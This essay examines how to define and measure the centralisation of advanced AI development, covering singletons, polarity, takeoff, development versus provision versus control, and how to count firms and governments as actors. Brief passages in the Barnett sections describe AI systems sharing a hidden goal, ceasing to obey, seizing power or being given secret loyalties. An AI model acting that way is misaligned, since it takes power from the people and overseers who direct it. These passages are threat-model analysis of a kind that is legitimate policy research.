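# How to define and measure the centralisation of advanced AI development

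## What centralised and decentralised AI development mean

The centralisation of AI development is the degree to which one decision-maker controls work on the most capable AI systems. In the most centralised case, a government or group of governments gathers the researchers and chips into one project and decides what it trains and when it stops. In the most decentralised case, many developers in many countries build systems of similar ability, and none of them needs another's permission to continue. People who work on AI policy disagree about which extreme is safer and which one the industry is moving towards. Some of that disagreement is about facts and values, but much of it comes from the word "centralised", which can describe firms, governments, AI systems or the people who give those systems orders. The same industry can look centralised in one of these senses and decentralised in another.

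Many arrangements fall between full centralisation and full decentralisation. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that calls for more attention to decentralised development, gives two examples: a few governments that each run a nationalised AI project, and a broad array of companies, nonprofits and public-interest groups that collaborate through shared initiatives. It isn't obvious which of these is more centralised. The first involves fewer actors, but if the companies and nonprofits in the second have pooled their work under one board, that board may decide more than any one of the governments could.

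### The basic terms

"Advanced AI" has no settled definition. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for such systems. In ordinary use, the phrase covers the best general-purpose systems of the day and the more capable ones that follow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person can, and superintelligence to one that far surpasses people. The choice of definition affects measurement. The same review cites work by Murdick and others, who found that how analysts define "AI research" affects which metrics they use to compare countries and laboratories, and therefore which country seems to be ahead.

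Developers train a model by running it on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so a developer that publishes them ("open weights") gives up much of its control over who uses it. Training takes compute, meaning computing capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word broadly, for the chips, software and data centres that AI development and deployment require, but many published counts cover only the chips. A project is an organised effort under one management to build the most capable systems. It can be a company, a division of a company or a state programme.

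A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current capability, but definitions vary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several criteria, including capability relative to today's best models, capability combined with danger to the public, and the amount of training compute. Its list also includes the view that "frontier AI" is just hype. Bengio and colleagues use a relative definition, treating frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. California's legislature set a fixed threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in an archive of AI legislation, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning.

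The number of developers counted depends heavily on whether the definition is relative or fixed. As chips get cheaper, more organisations cross a fixed threshold, so the industry appears to spread out even if the leader's advantage has not shrunk. A relative definition avoids this problem, but somebody has to judge how close to the best a developer must be. Fixed thresholds in computing have a poor record. According to the Institute for Law & AI, US export controls in the 1990s initially defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. California's legislators seem to have expected the same problem, because they ordered a state department to reassess their definitions every year, with the first assessment due by January 2027.

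### Singletons, poles and takeoff

Much of the vocabulary for centralised and decentralised AI development is older than the present industry. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no one could stop.

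Bostrom's term "singleton" describes who rules a world, not who builds its AI. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom even allows for a singleton that nobody set up, in which all sufficiently advanced cultures converge on the same values and those values take the place of an agency. A world with hundreds of AI developers could therefore be a singleton. Conversely, one country could merge all its AI laboratories into one project without producing a singleton, so long as other states could still threaten it. Whether a government qualifies also depends on what counts as the world. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

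The usual contrast to a singleton is a multipolar world. Scholars of international relations call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to how many great powers it has, so the Cold War, with two superpowers, was bipolar. Writers on AI have adopted these terms without agreeing on what counts as a pole. *The polarity problem* counts superintelligences, and calls a scenario unipolar if a single one shapes the future and multipolar if several do. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts countries, and its unipolar outcome is one nation gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to control the course of the future. Arnold and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* covers both cases by defining a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. If one nation won outright and ran four superintelligences that bargained with one another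 over how to shape the future, the outcome would be multipolar counting machines but unipolar counting nations.

"Takeoff", the other inherited word, refers to the way the world changes as powerful AI arrives, and for years people argued mainly about how fast that would be. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects the rival meanings. Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff by the time between a system of roughly human level and one of vast superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The same future could therefore be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition and a fast one by Christiano's. Larsen, in *Thomas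 Larsen's Shortform*, names "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts that AI safety debates should rely on less because they are so unclear.

The debate about how fast AI would advance was always also about how widely the progress would be shared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a single system to improve until the rest of the world could no longer control it. The economist Robin Hanson replied that no single project or small group of projects was likely to outstrip everyone else. People came to call Hanson's position "slow" takeoff. This is a bad label, since he thought AI could make the world economy double in a matter of months, with the growth widely shared.

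In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing AI takeoff by how widely it is distributed instead of by whether it is fast or slow. His spectrum, quoted in Barnett (2024), *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, runs from "concentrated" takeoff, within one organisation in one country, to "distributed" takeoff, which involves many organisations and countries. This is more useful to anyone interested in who will hold power. The ends of the spectrum are clear, but the middle is less so because Ngo combines the number of organisations with the number of countries. Twelve companies in one country are more distributed than three state laboratories in three countries by the first measure, but less distributed by the second. Barnett's own objection is that "concentrated" leaves open whether the speaker means the development of AI, its provision to users or control over what it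 does.

### Concentration is not centralisation

Concentration is how unequally a measurable quantity, such as compute, is divided among actors. Centralisation is how far one decision-maker controls development. People often use the words as synonyms, which does little harm in most industries because whoever owns most of something can usually decide what happens to it.

Ownership of AI compute can be evenly spread while control over AI development is concentrated. Five firms could each own a fifth of the world's AI compute, which is the most even split possible among five firms, yet all obey one government that tells them what to train, whom to serve and when to halt. That government would then make every important decision. Barnett describes an extreme case of this kind, in which all the relevant AI systems follow the direct orders of the US president. Conversely, a single company could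 own every AI chip in the world and rent them to two hundred independent developers under contracts that it cannot break. Ownership would then be fully concentrated, but two hundred separate managements would decide what to train.

Existing training runs show, on a small scale, the gap between where the chips are and who controls them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) sorts runs by the number of physical locations and the number of parties in charge. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 in one location, with one party in charge. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites, also with one party in charge. INTELLECT-1 drew on many contributors in many locations. The chart has only a question mark for the remaining combination, one location and many parties. GPT-4.5 therefore resembles INTELLECT-1 in having its chips spread across many sites, but resembles Grok 3 in having a single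 party that could call off the run.

Computer scientists have struggled to define decentralisation for longer than AI policy researchers have. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) find no universally accepted definition in computer science and criticise authors for repeatedly confusing decentralisation with distribution. Their main example is federated learning, in which many devices train a model on their own data and a central server combines the results. Machine-learning authors call this decentralised because the data stays on the devices. In the engineer Paul Baran's classic typology of networks, it is centralised because everything passes through one hub. Szeląg and colleagues also object to measuring decentralisation by counting participants or using the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. These measures show how much each participant holds,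 but not who depends on whom.

Szeląg and colleagues address this by specifying two things for every claim: the subject, which is the thing being examined, and the anchor, which is the respect in which it might have a centre, such as ownership or authority. They then distinguish λ, the number of points in the network that support the subject, from μ, the number of centres those points lead back to under the chosen anchor. If the subject is the compute of the five obedient firms, λ = 5. If the anchor is ownership and each firm has a different owner, μ = 5, but if the anchor is authority, μ = 1. The scheme was devised for communication systems, where an engineer can draw the graph from the design. A graph of who commands whom among firms and ministries is much harder to draw, so the notation is more useful here for making claims precise than for calculating λ and μ.

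### What a complete statement contains

A claim about the concentration of AI development has a definite meaning only if it specifies the quantity divided among actors, the units that hold it, the boundary within which their shares add up to the whole, the measure used to summarise those shares, and the date.

Few claims about AI centralisation specify a quantity, the units that hold it and the boundary within which it is measured. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) defines AI's "centralization problem" as the concentration of development, access and control among a few corporations, research institutions and governments, which combines three quantities and three kinds of holder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes its category "power centralization" as a concentration of power and resources. The anonymous experts quoted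 under that heading had quite different concerns. One worried about the data that the three largest private AI corporations might hold, another pointed to the top ten companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and a third pointed to AI resources in the global north. All three worries may be well founded, but no single measure could be used to test all three, because the quantity, units and boundary differ in each.

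Suppose ten firms each own a tenth of the world's training compute, and eight of them are based in one country. One observer says that nobody dominates AI, because the biggest player has 10 per cent. Another says that one player dominates AI, because it has 80 per cent. Both can be right, because their claims differ only in whether a "player" is a firm or a country.

| Part of the statement | First observer | Second observer |
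| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Training compute | Training compute |
| Units | Firms | Countries |
| Boundary | The world | The world |
| Measure | Share of the largest unit | Share of the largest unit |
| Date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

Neither observer has yet said anything about centralisation, which depends on who has power over the eight firms. The 80 per cent figure shows only where companies have their headquarters if the leading country's government has no such power, but it describes something close to a single decision-maker if that government can order all eight to stop. The five-part form can also express a claim about this power, with the authority to start, stop or redirect training as the quantity, but nobody publishes a table of who holds that authority.

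To fill in the parts of the statement, an analyst first chooses the quantity to measure, since different actors may build, supply and direct AI. The analyst then defines the units by deciding whether a company, its partners and the state backing them count as one actor or several, and what counts as one AI system. The analyst can then choose a boundary and a date, compute an index from the shares, and look separately for control that the shares don't measure.

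## Deciding what is shared out: building, supplying or directing AI

The companies that build AI models often don't run them for customers themselves, and the customers usually decide what a model works on at any given time. Matthew Barnett's October 2024 essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, therefore separates the concentration of AI into three dimensions: development, service provision, and control.

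### Barnett's three dimensions

Barnett defines AI development as concentrated if a handful of companies or governments produce most of the state-of-the-art models or most of the significant innovations. His test is the top developers' share, which an analyst can measure in compute, revenue or research breakthroughs.

Provision concerns who runs the models and offers them to users. A few developers can supply many independent providers by licensing their models to companies that host them on their own servers. Barnett proposes no statistic for provision, but his description implies counting independent hosts. This count would exclude companies that only resell access to the developer's own servers.

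Control is about who gives AI systems their orders and so decides what work they do. It is most concentrated if every system answers to one chain of command under a president. At the opposite extreme, billions of people each direct the AI they use, by renting it for particular tasks or typing into a chat window. Barnett also places at this end a case in which billions of AI agents autonomously pursue their own separate objectives. He counts control as decentralised in that case, even though no human has any, because his test includes whoever does the directing, human or not.

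In 2024 Barnett saw clear signs that development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that provision was consolidating, while control looked more diffuse.

### How the dimensions combine

Barnett thinks each dimension can vary independently. For example, a few organisations could build the models but license them widely, or a few could host the models but let users choose the tasks and fine-tune the models (train them further for a particular purpose). The table gives five combinations.

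| Builders | Hosts | Who directs the AI | Case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few | Many | Many users | Real: open-weight models such as GLM-5, which any company with suitable hardware can run |
| Few | Few | Many users | Real: Anthropic's Claude models, sold by Anthropic and a few cloud companies to millions of customers |
| Few | Few | A few organisations | Real: Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 |
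| Many | Few | Many users | Hypothetical: a hundred laboratories that sell their models only through one cloud company |
| Many | Many | One commander | Hypothetical: dozens of laboratories and hosts that all obey one government |

According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, codes about as well as comparable US models and costs far less to use. A venture capitalist quoted there estimates an 80 per cent chance that a startup seeking his firm's backing uses a Chinese open model. Zhipu cannot recall the copies it has published, but it still decides what goes into its next model and whether to publish it.

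The nearest real case to many builders under one commander came in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration would let it supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. One authority was deciding who could use the best models of two rival companies. This was still far from command, because the government did not decide what the models did or what the companies trained next, and OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks.

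### The fear of one misaligned AI

Barnett uses the distinction to reassess a common worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. The worry is that all the world's powerful AI systems effectively merge into one agent, which then has reason to seize power by force. Barnett points out that this scenario assumes concentrated control, with the AI itself as the controller. Concentrated development or provision is not enough, because if three companies built every model but millions of users directed them towards different goals, a single shared purpose would be less likely.

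This argument holds only if users' instructions determine the AI's actual goals. Suppose a developer's training left every copy of its model with the same hidden goal, and fine-tuning didn't remove it. Millions of people could be giving orders, and control would look diffuse until the copies stopped obeying. Diffuse control is therefore partly a result of alignment, and can't be used as independent evidence that misalignment is less dangerous. Concentrated development also matters more than Barnett allows, because it makes it more likely that most of the world's AI shares one flaw.

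### Do the three form a chain?

A commenter on the essay objected that the dimensions form a chain of dependencies. The commenter argued that if either development or provision is concentrated, the few who hold it can cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and expected them to do so. If both are diffuse, control must be diffuse too. The commenter doubted that anyone could control AI without access to the hardware and software, or that anything would stop someone who had that access.

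Control over AI can be centralised even when many companies develop and provide it, because a government can give orders to companies without owning a model or a chip. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes such an order. On 12 June 2026, the company received an export control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The same directive sent to fifty developers would have had much the same effect, provided the government could compel all fifty to comply.

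The claim that concentration lets a few companies cut off the rest is much stronger, though it does not apply to open-weight models. There are small examples of it. Brookings lists three cases in which Anthropic withdrew its models from competitors or their partners. Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf in April 2025, when OpenAI was close to buying it, then OpenAI itself that August, and xAI in January 2026. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*, reported that OpenAI later cut off Cursor, a programming tool, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. OpenAI said it did not trust SpaceX to comply with its service agreements.

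Barnett replied with a comparison to rented servers. Amazon hosts other companies' software and has the final say in a conflict, but renters decide in practice what runs on the servers because Amazon depends on their money and cannot feasibly use all the servers itself. He thought that contracts and law might one day protect users of AI as they protect a bank's customers, who control their money although the bank holds it. He added that the AIs themselves might resist a breach. That seems the weakest of his protections, since a developer that trains an AI strongly influences whose side it takes.

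Barnett also conceded that observers might believe control is decentralised when concentrated development or provision has in fact put it in a few hands. The government might even have had real control all along, since it could always pass a law to nationalise AI. He regards these as mistakes about where control lies, not as faults in the framework.

He is right that a causal link between two quantities doesn't make them the same. Height and weight are worth measuring separately even though tall people tend to be heavier. But the concession makes control much harder to observe. On the morning of 12 June a very large number of people directed Fable 5, and by that night nobody did. Any claim about control therefore needs to cover both who directs the AI from day to day and who can override them.

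### When rented control survives a crisis

A supplier loses much less by cutting off customers who have nowhere else to go. In March 2026 Brookings judged that customers did have alternatives, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered strong coding models and Chinese open models were also available. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the closed frontier. A software startup can tolerate that lag, but in a takeoff where each AI system quickly builds a better one, the whole crisis might last only four months.

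The law would also have to protect customers, and at present it mostly doesn't. Barnett's comparison with bank accounts describes rules that legislators could write, but current contracts mainly protect the supplier. The major developers' policies allow them to cut off competitors, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. According to Brookings, US antitrust law does not necessarily prohibit even a monopolist from refusing to deal with a competitor.

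Contracts help even less when the government orders the cut-off, and having several hosts didn't help in June 2026 either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the world's largest owners of computing hardware, but their cloud customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the controls had ended on 30 June and promised to restore the model on all three companies' clouds as quickly as possible.

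Developers themselves rent compute, which adds a link to the commenter's chain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some companies that rent out compute also compete with the developers they supply. SpaceX, for example, builds its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Separate ownership also gives developers' customers a little protection, because a developer may be unable to take over the machines a cloud company uses to run its models and use them for research. This protection is limited for Anthropic's customers, since Epoch AI estimates that such machines made up only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

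### If using AI pays more than selling it

The comparison with Amazon depends on Amazon having more servers than it can profitably use. A company will sell an extra hour of computing if a customer offers more than the company could gain by using it. An online shop benefits much less from extra servers once its website runs well, so it rents out the rest. A developer whose AI can do AI research might keep benefiting from using extra computing itself for much longer.

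Even cloud companies don't always give their customers first claim on AI chips. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that the company allocates chips first to its own applications, then to its research and product development, and last to Azure, its cloud business. Azure would have grown faster if it had received all the new chips, but Microsoft expected to make more from its own products.

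*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about what companies would do with AI that can automate AI research. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release these models, half expected them to stay internal and a fifth expected a public release. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so their reasons are more informative than these proportions.

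In 12 interviews participants worried about helping competitors, and in 10 they mentioned limited compute. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do the work of $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. On those figures, a customer would have to pay ten times what the compute cost to make selling it the better choice. But customers might value the same work just as highly and bid up the price. Shopping centres let units to shopkeepers for a similar reason, because a specialist can usually earn more from the space than the landlord could. A developer does better to use its compute internally if it can do something its customers can't, such as improving its own unreleased models, or if each sale strengthens a rival.

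Money is the strongest pressure in the other direction, and it came up in 10 of the interviews. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending in 2025 included about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. About 60 per cent of this compute spending was therefore already for the company's own purposes, but Anthropic also spent more than twice its revenue that year and needed investors to cover the difference.

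By autumn 2026 the sums were much larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts its cash at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company that has promised to spend about six times its cash can't easily give up its customers. Mowshowitz also concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that improves AI, an internal use that would make customers less important.

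According to Sacra, a research firm, about 11,900 large customers provided 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. In a shortage, the company could drop nearly all its users and keep most of its revenue, so the individual users whose numbers make control look diffuse have the least bargaining power.

A developer can also keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that developers may do this to build better products than their customers can. They would probably lose much of their income from selling direct access to models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has disavowed the idea.

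Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model is a mild precedent for limiting access to a developer's best model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use Mythos, because it considered existing safeguards insufficient, and released a public version less than three months later. Stratechery suspects that a shortage of compute was another reason. During those months, control of Anthropic's best model was concentrated, while control of its older models remained as diffuse as before. A claim about control should therefore also say which models it covers.

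Barnett's reply therefore holds under ordinary commercial conditions, in which suppliers need revenue and customers can switch. It doesn't hold when a government can give the supplier orders, and it would be much weaker if a company's internal AI research came to be worth more than its sales. The commenter's prediction about takeoff concerns these last two situations, where the commenter's argument is stronger.

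### Choosing the dimension from the question

The harm or benefit being studied should determine which dimension to measure. An analyst can identify what would have to happen for that harm or benefit to occur, then count the actors who could cause or prevent that event.

For theft of weights, the relevant number is how many organisations hold a copy, which is closest to provision. Wider provision increases this risk because each extra organisation with the weights is another target, unless the weights are open and there is nothing left to steal. The number of cloud services offering a model is a poor proxy for the number of organisations holding its weights, because the developer may run the model itself on another company's service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists some versions on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and others that Google manages, and describes a version on Microsoft's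 service as hosted by Anthropic.

Having more companies host a model can reduce monopoly pricing, but only if the hosts can compete on price. Any company can run an open-weight model and undercut the others, so the number of hosts matters. If one developer charges every host to use a closed model, even ten hosts may have little room to undercut one another, and the number of rival developers matters more. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 40, 27 and 21 per cent of the market for business customers at the end of 2025. None of them had a monopoly, but a customer unhappy with all three had few other large suppliers.

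Coup risk depends on who controls AI systems, and especially on who can override everyday users. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how power could shift at once if someone hacked AI systems, gave them secret or partisan loyalties, or seized control of them by policy, force or coercion. Any of these could happen without changing the number of builders or hosts. A supplier's power to refuse certain uses can be a safeguard. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic had earlier refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

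The dimension that matters for correlated failure, in which many AI services fail together, depends on the cause. A flaw from training affects every copy of a model, so the number of developers matters. A power cut affects one host's data centres, so the number of hosts matters. A legal order affects everyone within the issuing authority's reach, so counting hosts would have made Fable 5 seem safer than it was. Its users had to switch to an older Claude model or another developer, and two weeks later the same administration was deciding who could use OpenAI's newest model.

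## Deciding who counts as one actor, from firm to government

Several organisations count as one actor if the same people make the relevant decision for all of them. Organisations with separate legal names can therefore be one actor, but a shared owner or country isn't enough to show that they are. Who counts as an actor can also depend on the decision. In mid-June 2026, the US government decided whether foreigners could use Anthropic's newest models, while Anthropic still decided what to train next. The government should therefore be included when counting who could release those models, but not when counting who was training frontier models.

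### Six counting rules

An analyst can draw the line around an actor in at least six places. The table lists them from the narrowest unit to the widest.

| Unit | Evidence that its members decide as one | Error if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research team | One lead chooses the experiments and divides up the compute | The count misses a split that could produce a rival company |
| Legal company | One board can dismiss the managers who approve training runs | The count misses divisions that build competing models |
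| Corporate group | The parent sets the subsidiary's budget and can replace its head | The parent gets credit for decisions the subsidiary makes alone |
| Firms tied by investment or exclusive supply | The investor or supplier has blocked or changed a major decision, and the firm had nowhere else to go | Competitors look like one firm |
| All firms under one government | Officials have told several firms to start, stop or redirect work, and the firms obeyed | A country full of rivals looks like one project |
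| Alliance of states | A joint body can bind a member that voted against it | A state that could leave with its own chips and staff looks like part of a bloc |

Merging too many actors makes development look more centralised than it is. An analyst can also merge too few, for example by counting two companies separately when the same management runs both, which makes development look more dispersed than it is.

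An analyst can postpone the choice by recording the ties between organisations without merging any of them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) does this with an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents. Its network has about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that rarely appear, and distinguishes supply, investment, ownership and partnership ties. An analyst can merge organisations by ownership alone, then by investment as well, and see whether the conclusion changes. A missing tie is weak evidence of independence, though, because public documents leave out private deals.

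Even this dataset required a decision about units before the search could begin. Its 36 starting organisations include both DeepMind and Google AI. Listing them separately does little harm in a set of search terms, but using the same list to calculate shares would count Google as two actors.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Before the merger, counting by research team would have given two frontier efforts at Google, while counting by company would have given one. Both methods now give one, but the amount of compute attributed to it still depends on whether the actor is Google DeepMind or all of Google. Epoch AI credits Google DeepMind only with the compute that Google allocates to it for frontier AI and basic research. This excludes the chips that Google uses for tasks such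 as recommending advertisements, and those it rents to Anthropic. The split is imprecise because Epoch AI doesn't know how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary business.

Epoch AI's rule works well for identifying who is training models now. Google is the relevant actor if the question is who could stop DeepMind or suddenly double its resources, because the parent company allocates its chips.

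SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and Epoch AI now lists the laboratory as SpaceXAI, with compute that SpaceX allocates. The takeover put two companies into one group, but Elon Musk already ran both, so it probably changed the number of decision-makers less than the number of companies. Competitors also treat a corporate group as one actor. OpenAI, for example, stopped supplying Cursor because of Cursor's new owner.

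### Firms tied by investment and supply

Google also owns part of a competitor. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Google's stake after Anthropic's November stock-market listing at 13.7 per cent and Amazon's at 14.7 per cent. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8 per cent by converting notes it already holds. These stakes bring little formal power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the two companies' shares generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the voting power.

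Google and Amazon have other kinds of leverage over Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, notes that they rent Anthropic its chips and resell its models while selling AI of their own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

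Anthropic's heavy dependence on Google may well affect what it does. A revenue target, for example, gives it a reason to release a model it might otherwise have held back. But none of these terms lets Google choose what Anthropic trains, and Google still has good reason to compete. If a customer moves from Anthropic to Google, Google keeps all the profit. Its stake entitles it to only about 14 cents of each dollar that Anthropic makes, although rent and sales fees narrow the gap. In late 2026, the two are better counted as separate developers.

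Exclusive supply would be stronger grounds for counting a developer and its supplier as one actor. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave, a cloud company, in 2026, so no single supplier can shut it down completely, though one could still do serious damage. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Amazon-designed chips drew about half the power used by Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and Anthropic could not have replaced them in a week.

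Microsoft and OpenAI were once much closer to being a single actor. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) called OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite" and put Microsoft's stake at 49 per cent. Microsoft had supplied part of its investment as cloud credit, and it had ChatGPT's technology months before the public did. According to Common Wealth, Microsoft also pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models and build an application from the one it had. If so, an investor changed a decision about development, which is the evidence needed to count two firms as one actor.

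The events of November 2023 are harder to interpret. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who wanted to leave with him. He returned to OpenAI five days after his dismissal. Microsoft couldn't prevent the dismissal, but its offer made the board's decision much harder to sustain.

By late 2026 the case for counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one actor was weak. OpenAI had once relied exclusively on Microsoft for cloud computing (Associated Press, *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share*, 2026). Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, though they will normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains a major shareholder, and OpenAI will pay it a share of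 revenue until 2030, up to a cap. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft as building its own frontier models and free to compete with OpenAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI still do a great deal of business together. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from the relationship was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, with another $6.0 billion in unpaid bills at the end of that year. Sales on that scale give each company leverage over the other, but they don't show that either controls the other.

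OpenAI's measured size also depends on which machines are counted as its own. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks these machines could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent machines in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them.

Investment ties are less useful for deciding which firms count as one actor when the same investors back several competitors. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in 2026, which gave it roughly 5 per cent of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft was one of seven suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares.

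Epoch AI tracks five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceX's. They are five actors if each corporate group counts as one. If a direct stake of at least 10 per cent makes two developers one actor, Google and Anthropic merge and four actors remain. If sharing any corporate investor is enough, Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI add OpenAI to that group, leaving at most three. SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Google and Anthropic, so if any supply tie also merges firms, at most two actors remain, Meta and the other four combined. Even those two would merge if index funds counted as shared investors, because they own shares in nearly every large listed company.

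A looser threshold for treating firms as one actor can reduce the count from five to one even though nobody has gained any new power to give orders. Merging holders always raises the standard index of concentration, so an analyst could report a sharp increase that came entirely from the choice of threshold. It is safer to count firms separately until one can be shown to have made a decision for another, and to publish the looser count beside the strict one.

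### When a government becomes the actor

All five developers are American, so counting by country would also give one actor. But every state has jurisdiction over the companies on its territory, and if jurisdiction were enough to make companies one actor, every industry in every country would count as centralised.

When the law leaves decisions about development to the companies, that is a sign that the government merely has jurisdiction over them. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an example, a June 2026 executive order that invited developers to give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

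Funding is a closer tie, shown by contracts and grants. The important questions are how much of a developer's income or compute comes from the state, and whether the developer changes its plans to keep the money. Anthropic refused the US military some uses of its models, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government would not have needed the designation if it already directed Anthropic.

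Direction begins when a company needs permission or has to obey instructions. The clearest recent example is the Commerce Department's June letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export either model, or transfer it within the United States, to any foreign person. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the order restricted who could work on the models as well as who could buy them. The department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department revoked the order after 18 days. Until then, the government had the final say over access to two models from one company, which is much less than directing American AI development.

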